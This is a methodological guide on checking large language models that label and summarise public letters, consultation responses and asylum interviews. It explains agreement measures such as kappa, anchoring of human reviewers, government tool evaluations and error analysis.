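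3. Does the output impose a burden that someone may want to contest? If it selects people for investigation or counts towards a refusal, a transparent model is worth a noticeable loss of accuracy. The law may require the agency to give reasons anyway. If the output only brings help sooner, accuracy should count for more.

4. How many more people would the transparent model fail? The agency should test both models on the same sample of its own documents and express the gap in people. It should first build the best transparent model it can, since comparing an LLM with an old word list exaggerates the gap. If few people are affected, it should choose the transparent model. If many are and the output only brings help, it should use the opaque model, preferably with the rules running alongside.

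5. How quickly does the language change? A list that staff wrote before a new benefit existed won't include the benefit's name. An LLM may cope better with new wording, but either model should face a test on documents more recent than those used to build it, and fast-changing language means repeating the test more often.

6. Can the agency keep running the checks? Staff have to read samples of flagged and unflagged letters, and do so again after every update. Without this work, the agency cannot know whether the opaque model finds 1,800 people or 800. A transparent model is then the safer choice when the stakes are modest, because people can at least trace its false alarms. For letters from people in danger, an untested word list is not safe either, and the agency should keep caseworkers reading every letter promptly.

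## How closely should an opaque model agree with human readers?

Before an office relies on an opaque model, it can have people label some of the same letters and compare their answers with the model's. How much agreement to expect from the model depends on how often the office's own readers agree with each other, so the office has to measure that too. If caseworkers agree with each other on 95% of letters, a model that agrees with them on 80% is a poor substitute. If they agree with each other on only 80%, the same model does about as well as another caseworker would.

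### Setting up the comparison

The office should draw the letters at random, because staff who pick examples tend to pick clear ones. It also needs a codebook that defines each label and settles borderline cases, such as whether a letter from a worried neighbour counts as one from a person at risk. At least two people then label every letter in the sample blind, without seeing each other's labels or the model's. The office compares the model with each reader and the readers with each other, so it doesn't have to assume that any one reader's labels are correct. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) used this design on 96 research papers, treating the LLM as a third reader alongside two people.

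A codebook needs its own trial. For one question in a consultation on transport strategy, researchers at the Department for Transport drafted a codebook from 50 responses, then worked separately to label the next 50 with it. When they found something it didn't cover, they discussed it and added a code. The final test should exclude any letters that staff used to write the codebook or the LLM's instruction, because staff adjusted the wording to fit those letters.

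Readers often settle their differences afterwards to produce one agreed set of labels. Before they do, the office should record how closely their original labels agree, or it will lose its benchmark. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, recorded agreement first.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two people each read 1,000 letters and decide whether each one is urgent.

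| | Second reader: urgent | Second reader: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: urgent | 30 | 20 |
| First reader: not urgent | 20 | 930 |

They give the same answer on 960 letters, so their raw agreement is 0.96. This sounds excellent, but most of it comes from letters that are obviously not urgent. Each reader marks 5% of letters as urgent. Two people who marked 5% at random, without reading anything, would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the readers cover:

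kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In the table, of the 50 letters that one reader marked as urgent, the other marked only 30, so 0.58 is a fairer summary than 0.96. If half of the letters had been urgent and the readers had still disagreed on 40, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.92.

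Researchers often use verbal labels for kappa values. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) uses a scale on which values above 0.4 are "moderate", those above 0.6 "substantial" and those above 0.8 "almost perfect". The Department for Transport also cites a stricter scale, on which 0.6 to 0.79 is only moderate. Neither scale reflects how serious a disagreement would be. An office might accept a kappa of 0.58 for sorting complaints by subject, but not for finding people in danger.

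Kappa can also be very low when raw agreement is high. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how the QAnon conspiracy movement damages relationships, an LLM and a human reader looked for sadness in 100 posts. They agreed on 90% of the posts and the LLM's F1 was 0.946, but kappa was only 0.26. The study attributes the low kappa to very high chance agreement, since nearly all the posts were sad, and treats accuracy and F1 as better guides to the LLM's usefulness. But the published figures imply that the LLM found sadness in 98 posts and the reader in 88, so a program that always answered "sad" would have had an F1 of 0.94. The low kappa correctly indicated that the LLM had barely shown it could recognise a post without sadness.

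In the extreme case, one reader gives the same answer every time, and kappa is exactly 0 however often the other reader agrees. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things*, which therefore also reports raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, a measure that estimates chance agreement differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that no single measure is enough. For ratings on a scale, it recommends a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For yes-or-no labels, an office can publish the four counts in the table so that anyone can calculate the agreement measures.

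### Blind and non-blind tests of the same tool

The Department for Transport's consultation tool uses LLMs to propose a list of themes, which officials revise, and then to assign themes from the revised list to each response. The second stage, called theme mapping, is easier to score because disagreement over which themes exist raises separate problems.

The department tested the mapping in two ways. In the blind tests, people had labelled the responses without seeing the tool's output. In the non-blind tests, social researchers looked at the tool's labels on responses from live consultations and changed any they disagreed with. The evaluation then compared the tool's original labels with the amended ones.

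| | Blind | Staff amended the tool's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Because a response can have several themes, the department calculated F1 for each response and averaged the scores. If the tool assigns "cost" to a response and the reader assigns "cost" and "safety", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

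Recall hardly differs between the two columns, but precision differs a lot. In the blind tests, the tool assigned many themes that the human readers had not, whereas the researchers who reviewed its labels seldom removed any. This would happen if reviewers accepted plausible labels that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

However, the gap does not isolate that effect, because the questions were different. Six of the seven non-blind questions came from a single consultation on booking driving tests, and those responses may have been easier to label. People wrote the list of themes for the blind tests, while the tool drafted it for the live consultations. The department had also upgraded the tool before the driving test consultation.

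The blind kappa of 0.71 should be judged against how well people agree on the same responses. For eight of the 11 questions, three crowd-workers (people paid by the task online) had labelled each response, and the department scored the tool against the label that at least two of them chose. A majority vote cancels out individual slips, so it is easier to match than any one person. When the department compared the tool with individual crowd-workers instead, kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.56. Kappa between the crowd-workers themselves ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the tool's agreement with them was 0.02 to 0.05 higher on every question. The tool could therefore stand in for one of these crowd-workers, but that is a low standard where kappa between people is only 0.34.

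The department had figures from its own researchers for two questions, each based on 50 responses, and they point in opposite directions.

| Question | Kappa between two people | Kappa between the tool and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Transport survey of residents of Kharkiv | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Call for ideas on transport strategy | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The tool beat the human benchmark on the Kharkiv survey, which was one of the live pilots, where the reader had seen the tool's labels. It fell short on the strategy question, for which the reader had not seen them.

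That is only one question of each kind, and the strategy figures may not be comparable. The raw agreement and kappa imply that the labels were less than half as common when people were compared with each other as when they were compared with the tool. This could happen if the researchers measured their own agreement on narrow codes that they later merged into broader themes. The department concludes that the tool performs comparably to human experts. The blind evidence supports this for crowd-workers, but the only blind evidence for the department's own researchers is one question, on which the tool did worse.

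### Readers who have seen the answer

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. This can affect how they check each other's work as well as a model's. The department's researchers coded the strategy question separately and reached a kappa of 0.77. They then took a faster approach to two other questions, in which each researcher coded one question alone and reviewed a tenth of the other's codes. Their agreement was 0.99. The questions may have been easier, but two independent readers would be unlikely to agree that closely on what a member of the public meant.

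Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured anchoring directly in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by giving the same texts to readers with and without an LLM's suggestions. They used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and 20 labels that community workers had devised. Five crowd-workers labelled each excerpt unaided, and other groups of five labelled it with GPT-4's suggestions on the screen. A label counted as correct if at least three of the five chose it.

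The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against unaided readers and 0.79 when scored against readers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. Telling readers that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. The readers also agreed with each other more. All five readers chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, and 8% when they worked unaided. An agency would be misled if it took high agreement between its reviewers as a sign of reliable labels.

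Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with another LLM, Llama 3.1, and its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when readers could see its suggestions. Readers had moved towards whichever model they were shown. The two LLMs agreed with each other at only 0.62, and they can't both have been right where they differed, so the suggestions did more than help readers notice things they had missed.

Anchoring also changed the findings. Unaided readers labeled four excerpts as describing vaccine decisions based on data, while readers who saw GPT-4's suggestions labeled 19 that way. A health department using the second set of labels might have decided to publish more statistics.

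The task was hard and open to interpretation, and specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd-workers did. But the crowd-workers were not rushing. When they had suggestions, they spent more than a minute on each excerpt on average, though that includes time spent on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

### Consult

Consult is a similar tool built by the Incubator for AI, a technical team in the British government. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a test with 125 reviewers on DWP's consultation about reforming disability and health benefits. None of the reviewers worked blind, because they saw responses beside the themes that Consult had assigned and ticked or unticked themes where they disagreed.

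| Phase | Responses | Comparison | Identical themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double review | 17,000 | Two reviewers with each other | 65% | 0.710 |
| Single review | 70,738 | Consult with one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process, because Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the two scores come from different phases and different samples, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the phases. If that feedback made the themes clearer, two reviewers might also have agreed more in the second phase. Their agreement couldn't be measured then, because each response had only one reviewer.

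The comparison also favours the tool by design, because both reviewers start from its labels. If each reviewer changes a random quarter of the responses, each agrees with the tool on 75% of them. But the reviewers agree with each other on only slightly more than 56% (0.75 × 0.75), because they usually disagree when either one changes a label. The tool would have the higher agreement rate even if every change were a mistake.

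The median review took 19 seconds. In reviews that took 10 to 20 seconds, the responses averaged 33 words, which most people can read in about eight seconds. That leaves perhaps ten seconds to consider a list that averaged eight common themes per question, plus some rarer ones. This is enough time to notice a wrong theme on the screen, but hardly enough to search the list for missing ones. Still, the reviewers were not just clicking through, since they spent longer on longer responses and made an average of 0.4 changes even in reviews of under five seconds.

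The evaluation also checked whether the reviewers' changes affected the order of the themes, which often matters more to a minister than the exact counts. Themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses moved by half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved by more than two places. This is reassuring about the changes reviewers made, but the check could not detect labels that they accepted only because they were already there.

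### From 0.46 to 0.86

The most puzzling result, reported in the annex, comes from a batch of responses submitted by a campaign website. The Incubator for AI tested Consult on three of the campaign's questions. In double review, Consult's F1 was 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers' F1 with each other was 0.48. In a later single review of 500 other responses per question, Consult's F1 was 0.86.

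The low scores are a worse sign than they look, because both reviewers started from Consult's labels. That should have kept them closer to Consult than to each other. Instead, they agreed slightly more with each other, so they must often have made the same corrections. When two people independently make the same correction, they have probably found a real error. The reviewers also overruled many of the labels they saw, which shows that anchoring has limits.

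The score may have jumped to 0.86 because the tool improved. The campaign test followed the same structure as the main one, so officials may have rewritten confusing themes between the phases, making them easier for everyone to apply. The second set of reviewers may also have been less thorough or more willing to accept a borderline label. A sample with more short, simple responses would raise the score too. In the only phase that measured both, Consult's agreement with people was slightly lower than people's agreement with each other, though the Incubator for AI takes the two phases together as evidence that Consult matches, and may surpass, the usual agreement between people.

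The office could have narrowed down the explanation by having two people label a few hundred of the later responses blind, using the final themes. A high agreement score between them would have shown that the themes had become clearer, while a low one, alongside the tool's 0.86, would have pointed to lenient reviewing. The office could also have run the final version of the tool on the earlier responses to check whether it now made the corrections that both reviewers had agreed on.

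Consult had less of an advantage in an earlier test. In another *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found an F1 of 0.76 between Consult and single reviewers who had seen the labels. They cite a score of 0.81 between two reviewers in a previous test on different material.

*DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Department for Transport has rolled out its tools, and *Consult* (2026), a government guidance page, gives 2027 as the planned date for the Consult tool's full rollout across government. The department treats a formal check of the mapping as optional for each consultation because it considers staff time better spent reviewing the list of themes. That may be sensible for a typical consultation, but it relies on the evaluation scores holding for new subjects,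 and the blind F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 between questions.

### A test for replacing a reader

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is good enough to replace a human reader. Kappa and F1 alone don't answer that question. The procedure requires at least three human readers and usually 50 to 100 texts that they have labelled independently.

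Suppose three caseworkers have labelled the same 100 letters. The test compares the model with one of them, Priya, by checking which agrees with more of the other two caseworkers on each letter. They tie on 80 letters, Priya does better on 12, and the model does better on 8. Ties count for both, so Priya is at least as good as the model on 92 letters, and the model is at least as good as Priya on 88. Priya's lead is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04.

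The model doesn't have to beat Priya. Because it is much cheaper, the test allows it to be slightly worse, by a margin called epsilon, and asks whether the data show convincingly that Priya's true lead is smaller than this margin:

t = (lead − epsilon) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

n is the number of letters, and s is the standard deviation of the result per letter, counting +1 when Priya does better, −1 when the model does and 0 for a tie. Here s is about 0.45. With an epsilon of 0.2, t is −3.6. If Priya's true lead were as large as 0.2, a result like this would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the model wins against her. With an epsilon of 0.1, t is only −1.3, which is not convincing, so the model does not win against her. The test then sets aside each of the other caseworkers in turn, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it wins against at least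 half of the readers.

The choice of epsilon can therefore decide the result. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled readers and 0.2 for experts, because experts are the most expensive. This makes sense for a research budget, but with letters from people in danger, it allows the model to fall furthest behind the readers whose judgement matters most. An office doing such work should choose a small epsilon, whatever its caseworkers cost.

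Rare labels are also a problem. If only two letters in 100 are urgent, a model that never flags anything does as well as careful caseworkers on almost every letter and easily passes the test. An office looking for rare letters would need the variant of the test that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

They tried the test on ten collections of texts and images with six LLMs that are now old. On nine of the ten, at least one LLM passed with some form of instruction. But an overall pass could hide failures. In one collection, experts rated LLMs' replies to queer teenagers seeking emotional support. GPT-4o passed overall, but every LLM failed on four of the ten qualities that the experts rated. The LLMs often failed on qualities that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of the teenager's situation. An agency should test each important label separately, because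 a model that identifies debt well may still miss despair.

The test requires the same people to label all the texts, which is awkward for an office where staff share out the reading. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its program repeatedly draws a random set of texts, picks three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's. It then measures agreement before and after the replacement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of readers. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human readers have an alpha of 0.60, replacing one of them may lower it only as far as 0.56. A model that never flagged anything should fail, because alpha corrects for chance.

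Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI, on 20 collections. Models passed in 35% of model-collection pairs with a standard instruction to reason step by step, and in 47% with the best instruction for each pair. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model they tried passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but every model failed on a collection about loneliness, even though the human readers agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.90). High agreement between people therefore doesn't mean that a model will do the task well.

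Passing either test shows only that a model is about as good as the readers it was compared with. If those readers were careless or all missed the same things, the model may be no better. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, and found in simulations that a model answering at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. When agreement is that low, the office should rewrite its codebook before it tests any model.

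### How many letters to read

The uncertainty in a score shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so to halve it, people must read four times as many responses. In Consult's evaluation, which used 70,738 responses, the 95% confidence interval around the F1 ran from 0.813 to 0.818. A later check on 3,400 responses, made after the consultation had closed, gave an F1 of 0.849 with an interval from 0.839 to 0.860. At the same rate, 50 responses would give a margin of nearly 0.09 either way, so the department's two small comparisons between human readers are weak evidence.

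The larger samples did not reduce anchoring. A narrow interval means that another sample, reviewed in the same way, would give nearly the same score. If reviewers see the tool's labels, reading 70,000 responses only measures the inflated score more precisely. An agency with limited time would learn more from 300 responses that two people had labelled blind.

A model that fails the alternative annotator test can pass when more letters are labelled. If the caseworkers had labelled 400 letters and the proportions had stayed the same, the model would have beaten Priya even with an epsilon of 0.1. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts were often enough for their version. In their simulations, the test accepted 88% of the models that were better than the human readers with a sample of that size, and 98% with 200 texts.

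Rare labels require a far larger sample. In the example with 1,000 letters and a kappa of 0.58, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.70, because only 70 of the letters were marked urgent by anyone. With 100 letters in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.95, too wide to be useful.

The share of urgent letters that a model misses is just as hard to estimate precisely. If 1% of letters are urgent, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten. If the model misses two of those, its true miss rate could be from 3% to 56%. With 100 urgent letters and 20 misses, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%, but finding 100 urgent letters by random sampling means reading about 10,000 letters. The office can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from letters that its word list flagged but the model did not, where misses are probably more common. It must then give each of these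 letters less weight in the results, because they were more likely to be selected.

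## How can themes and summaries be checked when several readings are defensible?

Kappa and F1 score a label by whether it matches someone else's. That works for "urgent" and "not urgent", but often not for what a letter is about. For example, a convenience store worker wrote to the US Department of Agriculture about a plan to tighten the rules on what shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the American food benefit. The worker objected to keeping a fixed number of items on display because perishable food would spoil. One reader might file this under burdens on small shops and another under food waste. Neither would have misread the comment, but each label would count as an error when scored against the other.

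How a model groups comments can change what a minister learns, even when every label is correct. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 300 welcome better access to healthy food and 400 object to the cost to shops. A model that keeps the objections together will report "burden on shops" as the leading theme. Another might split them into spoilage (150), shelf space (130) and refrigeration (120), and report "healthy food" as the leading theme, twice as common as the next.

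### Four models and one set of comments

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, measured how far this happens with the real comments on the SNAP rule. They gave all 1,260 comments to four LLMs and asked whether each writer supported or opposed the rule and what the main argument was, in one or two words. They used five versions of the instruction: a minimal one, one with headings and bullet points, one with near-synonyms swapped in, one that told the model to act as a senior policy analyst, and one with examples and more detailed guidance. In a separate test, the models had to choose the main argument from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same comments.

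The accuracy figures come from 150 comments that the research team labelled. The first two columns of figures are averages over the five wordings.

| Model | Support or opposition correct (%) | Different themes, own labels | Theme correct, expert list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5 | 232 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7 | 237 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3 | 162 | 55 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6 | 137 | 41 |

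An agency that chose its model by accuracy on support and opposition would have picked Mistral, which was the worst at themes. Mistral's lead over the least accurate model on support and opposition was only about four comments in 150.

The number of themes exaggerates the differences somewhat, since a model may use many of its labels only once. Najera and colleagues therefore also calculated entropy, which measures how evenly the comments are spread:

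H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of comments under each theme. A model that put half the comments under each of two themes would have an entropy, H, of 1. In general, 2 to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally common themes, which is about 64 for Gemini and about 36 for Mistral.

Changing the model also altered the labels more than rewording the instruction did. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two lists share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. It averaged 0.13 for one model under different wordings and 0.03 for different models. If each list had 150 labels, about 35 would be shared under different wordings and about 9 between different models. An agency that tests several instructions on a single LLM will therefore see only part of the variation.

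To find where the models disagreed, the study compared the theme that each of the four models most often assigned to a given comment. The table shows the percentage of comments in each group.

| Result | Models' own labels | Expert list |
|---|---|---|
| All four gave the same theme | 1.4 | 29.9 |
| Two different themes | 13.9 | 49.0 |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3 | 12.4 |
| Disagreement over support or opposition | 6.3 | 8.7 |

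Differences in wording probably account for much of the startling 1.4% figure. One comment that the study counts as a deep disagreement had most often received the labels "Reduced Access", "Access Exception", "Access" and "Food Access". All four models classified it as opposed to the rule, and an official would probably treat at least three of the labels as the same point. About 475 of the comments are near-copies of nine campaign letters, so the models' treatment of a few texts could also change the percentages considerably.

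The figures for the expert list are harder to dismiss, because the models were choosing from the same 17 categories. All four still agreed on fewer than a third of the comments. This is partly because the models had to pick one category and several overlap, including "Food access", "Access to Healthy Food", "Nutrition", "Health" and the relationship between nutrition and health. Nearly all of these fit one dietetic intern's reason for supporting the rule, which was that millions of families cannot "better their health and prevent disease through nutrition" because they lack money and access to healthy food.

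Najera and colleagues argue that the expert list suppresses deep disagreement without resolving it. They are partly right, because having to choose one theme per comment hides the second argument in a comment that makes two. But some of the fall from 78.3% to 12.4% must come from removing synonyms, which is an improvement. An agency could keep that improvement and avoid some of the harm by letting the model assign several themes to a comment, as the Department for Transport's consultation tool does.

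It is also hard to judge how bad a theme accuracy of 41% is, or how good 70% is, because the categories assigned to the 150 comments reflect one reading, and the study gives no figure for how often a second person would have chosen the same ones.

### Sending disputed comments to people

Most systems that use several LLMs combine their answers into one, for instance by a vote. Najera and colleagues instead propose that the agency keep every model's label, sort the comments by type of disagreement, and have people read those on which the models differ. The reviewer can then see the available readings and decide which way of organising the comments suits the purpose.

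How much reading this saves depends on what counts as disputed. With the expert list, the models differed in some way on 883 of the 1,260 comments, which would take about 147 hours to read at ten minutes each. Reading only the comments with three or four themes, or with a dispute over support and opposition, would reduce this to 266 comments and about 44 hours. Reading each campaign letter once would save more. With the models' own labels, the method would save hardly any reading, since the models disagreed on all but 18 comments.

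The researchers tried out the human part on 40 comments, ten from each row of the table. One person and the four LLMs labelled the comments separately, then saw each other's labels and could revise their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini changed nine labels each, Llama and Mistral 17 each, and the person 21. In 12 of those 21 changes, the person switched to a theme that at least one LLM had given in the first round, and in the other nine, to a theme that no LLM had given.

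Some of these changes may have made the labels worse. The person first labelled the dietetic intern's comment as saying that the proposal "improves health of less-affluent people", then broadened this to "population health outcomes" after reading a quotation picked out by an LLM. The original label seems closer to the comment, which is about families held back by "financial limitations". Because a model's suggestions can strongly anchor a reader, an agency should keep both the label written before seeing them and the revised one.

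In some disagreements, at least one reading is wrong. A letter from rural Wisconsin described people with little transport who use SNAP at small local shops. Gemini labelled it "Improves participant nutrition" and the person labelled it "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity". These labels seem to put the writer on opposite sides of the rule, though the study treats them as a difference in framing. Someone needs to reread the letter to settle which is right. Reviewers should first check a disputed comment for an outright mistake, and accept several readings only if the text supports each one.

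The evidence for the proposal is still thin. It comes from one technical set of comments and one human annotator, and the counts of revisions do not measure whether the labels got better. The counts also depend on which labels the researchers merged. Merging some by hand reduced the share of Llama's revised labels that counted as new from half to 30%. The study also did not test whether a report produced this way would serve officials better than one from a single model.

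Agreement between models can be misleading, because LLMs trained on similar text may all overlook the same argument. An agency that has people review only the comments on which the models disagree would miss these cases. It should also give reviewers a random sample of comments on which the models agreed, and have them label these without seeing the models' labels.

### Summaries by staff and by software

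Summaries are even harder to check by counting, since two good summaries of the same document may have almost no sentences in common. Assessors can instead mark each summary against what its readers need. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, tried this with five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Staff and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each summarised the submissions, focusing on mentions of ASIC and calls for more regulation. Assessors who were not told which summaries came from software gave the staff 81% of the available marks and the model 47%. The model did especially badly at finding references to ASIC and giving their context and page numbers.

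That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered five documents and current LLMs are far more capable than Llama 2. Newer tests suggest that the typical fault has changed. In the test of medical answers by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted its source accurately, but the quotation often supported only part of the claim. Illingworth informally tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. Omissions are the hardest fault to see, because a reader who has only the summary has no sign that anything is missing.

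### The asylum interviews

Britain's asylum summaries show how checking can change when a tool moves from a pilot to ordinary use. The Home Office ran its pilot in two eight-week phases in 2024, with up to 60 decision-makers using summaries and 15 working without them. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The Home Office then examined a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar proportions met its quality standard.

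This comparison offers limited reassurance because specialists had already withdrawn the faulty 9%, so it covers only decisions made with summaries that had passed. It can't show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one. The ministry also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which appears to mean six of the 26 people who answered the survey. Only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring early in any rollout and a full evaluation after deployment.

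The tool went live on 27 April 2026. A member of Parliament had asked how the ministry would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the minister cited the rule that staff must read all the evidence, and regular checks on interviews and decisions. Evaluation of the summaries and a way to report errors in them were still "being set out", and would follow the approach already used for the ministry's other asylum tool, which answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. Testing of that tool had stopped by August, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an October 2026 article from EIN, an immigration law information service.

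Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed. Illingworth reports that summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, where 30 out of 56 failed. If we treat the second review as final, 15% of the original sample failed.

Open Rights Group, as quoted by EIN, calls both figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. With 203 summaries, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points, so even the 15% figure is probably a real increase if the sample was random. But the ministry has not published how it chose the summaries, and it has changed the standard since the pilot. In the pilot, a summary was removed if it was inaccurate or had missing information. Since the rollout, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency.

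The marking form has a separate relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. Illingworth found that a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. Omissions may still count indirectly, because a specialist could call a summary with serious gaps useless for orientation. But a summary that reads well could pass even if it leaves out the one fact on which a claim depends.

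Based on the ministry's average caseload, there were roughly 70,000 cases over the four months. At failure rates of 15% and 22%, about 10,000 to 15,500 summaries would have failed. Caseworkers sent seven reports to the error inbox in that time. Even if the true number of failures was a tenth of the estimate, caseworkers reported almost none of them. An agency cannot treat a lack of staff complaints as evidence that a tool works.

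Outsiders have had little chance to check for themselves. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator ruled that the ministry could withhold material about the pilot's evaluation, partly to protect policy formulation (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). Ministers have declined to commission an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration" (quoted by Illingworth). Early deployment is a reason to audit now rather than later, since faults found early affect fewer people.

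### Checking a summary

Suppose an asylum claimant says this in an interview:

"They came to the house twice. The second time they beat my brother. I was at my aunt's. I didn't go to the police, because the officer there is their cousin. It was March, I think. After the funeral I lost track of the days."

A fluent summary could go wrong in several ways.

| Fault | Sentence in the summary | What the claimant said |
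|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | "Attackers beat the claimant at home." | They beat the brother, and the claimant was elsewhere |
| Omission | "The claimant did not report the attack." | The police officer was related to the attackers |
| Changed emphasis | "The claimant could not date the attack with certainty", as the opening sentence | The date was a passing uncertainty, with a reason |

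To find unsupported statements, a person splits the summary into single claims and looks in the transcript for a passage that supports each one. This check would catch the claim about the beating but would pass the sentence about the police, which is true but incomplete.

Checking for omissions starts with the transcript, not the summary. Two specialists who have not seen the summary read the transcript and each list the facts that a decision-maker must know. They then look for those facts in the summary. Their lists will differ because more than one reading is defensible, but the facts on both lists are a fair minimum, and a summary that omits any of them should fail. An average score is not strict enough. If each of ten essential facts has a 97% chance of appearing, and the chances are independent, about one summary in four will lack at least one of them.

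Errors of emphasis are the hardest to test for because every sentence in the summary can be accurate. The agency can give some caseworkers only the summary and others only the transcript, and ask both groups what the main ground of the claim is and what they would follow up. People who read the same transcript will not all give the same answers. If the summary readers differ from the transcript readers by more than the transcript readers differ from each other, the summary has changed the message. For consultations, the same test can show whether the summary has dropped a small group's objection or turned "some respondents" into "respondents".

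Access to the original makes all of this easier. If every sentence in a summary carried the number of the interview question it came from, a caseworker could check the account of the beating in seconds. Some users in the pilot said they saved little time because the summaries had no such references. The agency also has to check that the software received the whole original. Among the SNAP comments, 13 scanned attachments came through as about 15 characters of garbled text, and a model may well produce a confident label or summary from whatever else is in the file.

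The claimant is best placed to notice an omission, but can correct only the record of the interview and does not see the summary. Three barristers consider parts of the ministry's practice likely to be unlawful, particularly where it does not tell applicants about the tools, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. Whatever the courts decide, showing claimants the summary would add a check that no specialist can fully replace.

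Checking every summary this thoroughly would take more time than the tool is meant to save. The pilot's saving of 23 minutes was 32%, so reading a transcript without the tool took about 72 minutes, three times as long as the saving. Checking a random sample is more practical. Having two specialists each read 400 transcripts would take about 960 hours and would measure a failure rate of 22% to within four percentage points. If the tool really saves 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases, that is less than 4% of the time saved.

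## What mistakes does the model make, and how do they distort the totals?

Kappa and F1 measure how often a model and human readers disagree, but error analysis is needed to find out which letters the model gets wrong. Two models with the same F1 can make different mistakes: one might misread sarcasm, while the other might misread letters that hint at suicide. Error analysis also matters for statistics, because a model that has more false alarms than missed cases will produce a total that is too high.

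### Sorting the errors

The office in the earlier example receives 100,000 letters a year and uses an opaque model to find people at risk. The model flags 3,000 letters, of which 1,200 are false alarms, and misses 200 people. Suppose staff check a random tenth of the flagged letters and a random tenth of the rest, and find 120 false alarms and 20 misses. Checking the 9,700 unflagged letters adds little work if caseworkers eventually read every letter, because they only have to record what they find.

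Staff then read each error, note what probably caused it, group the causes and count them. They also weight each kind of error by the harm it does. Here a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, so the office would accept 100 needless early readings, or about eight hours of work, to avoid one miss.

| Probable cause | Error | Number | Harm of each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of speech ("this form is killing me") | False alarm | 70 | 1 | 70 |
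| Danger that ended years ago | False alarm | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Despair that the writer only hints at | Miss | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Scanner lost the second page | Miss | 8 | 100 | 800 |

Figures of speech cause half of the errors but only 3% of the harm. A team trying to raise accuracy would start with them, even though the scanner causes 38% of the harm with only 6% of the errors. A better model wouldn't prevent the scanner errors, because it still wouldn't receive the second page of those letters.

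The counts are comparable only because staff checked both groups at the same rate. If the rates had differed, staff would have had to weight the errors to account for the difference.

Staff can only guess why an opaque model flagged a letter, but they can often test the guess. For example, they can delete "this form is killing me" from the letter and run the model on it again. If the model still flags the letter, something else caused the flag.

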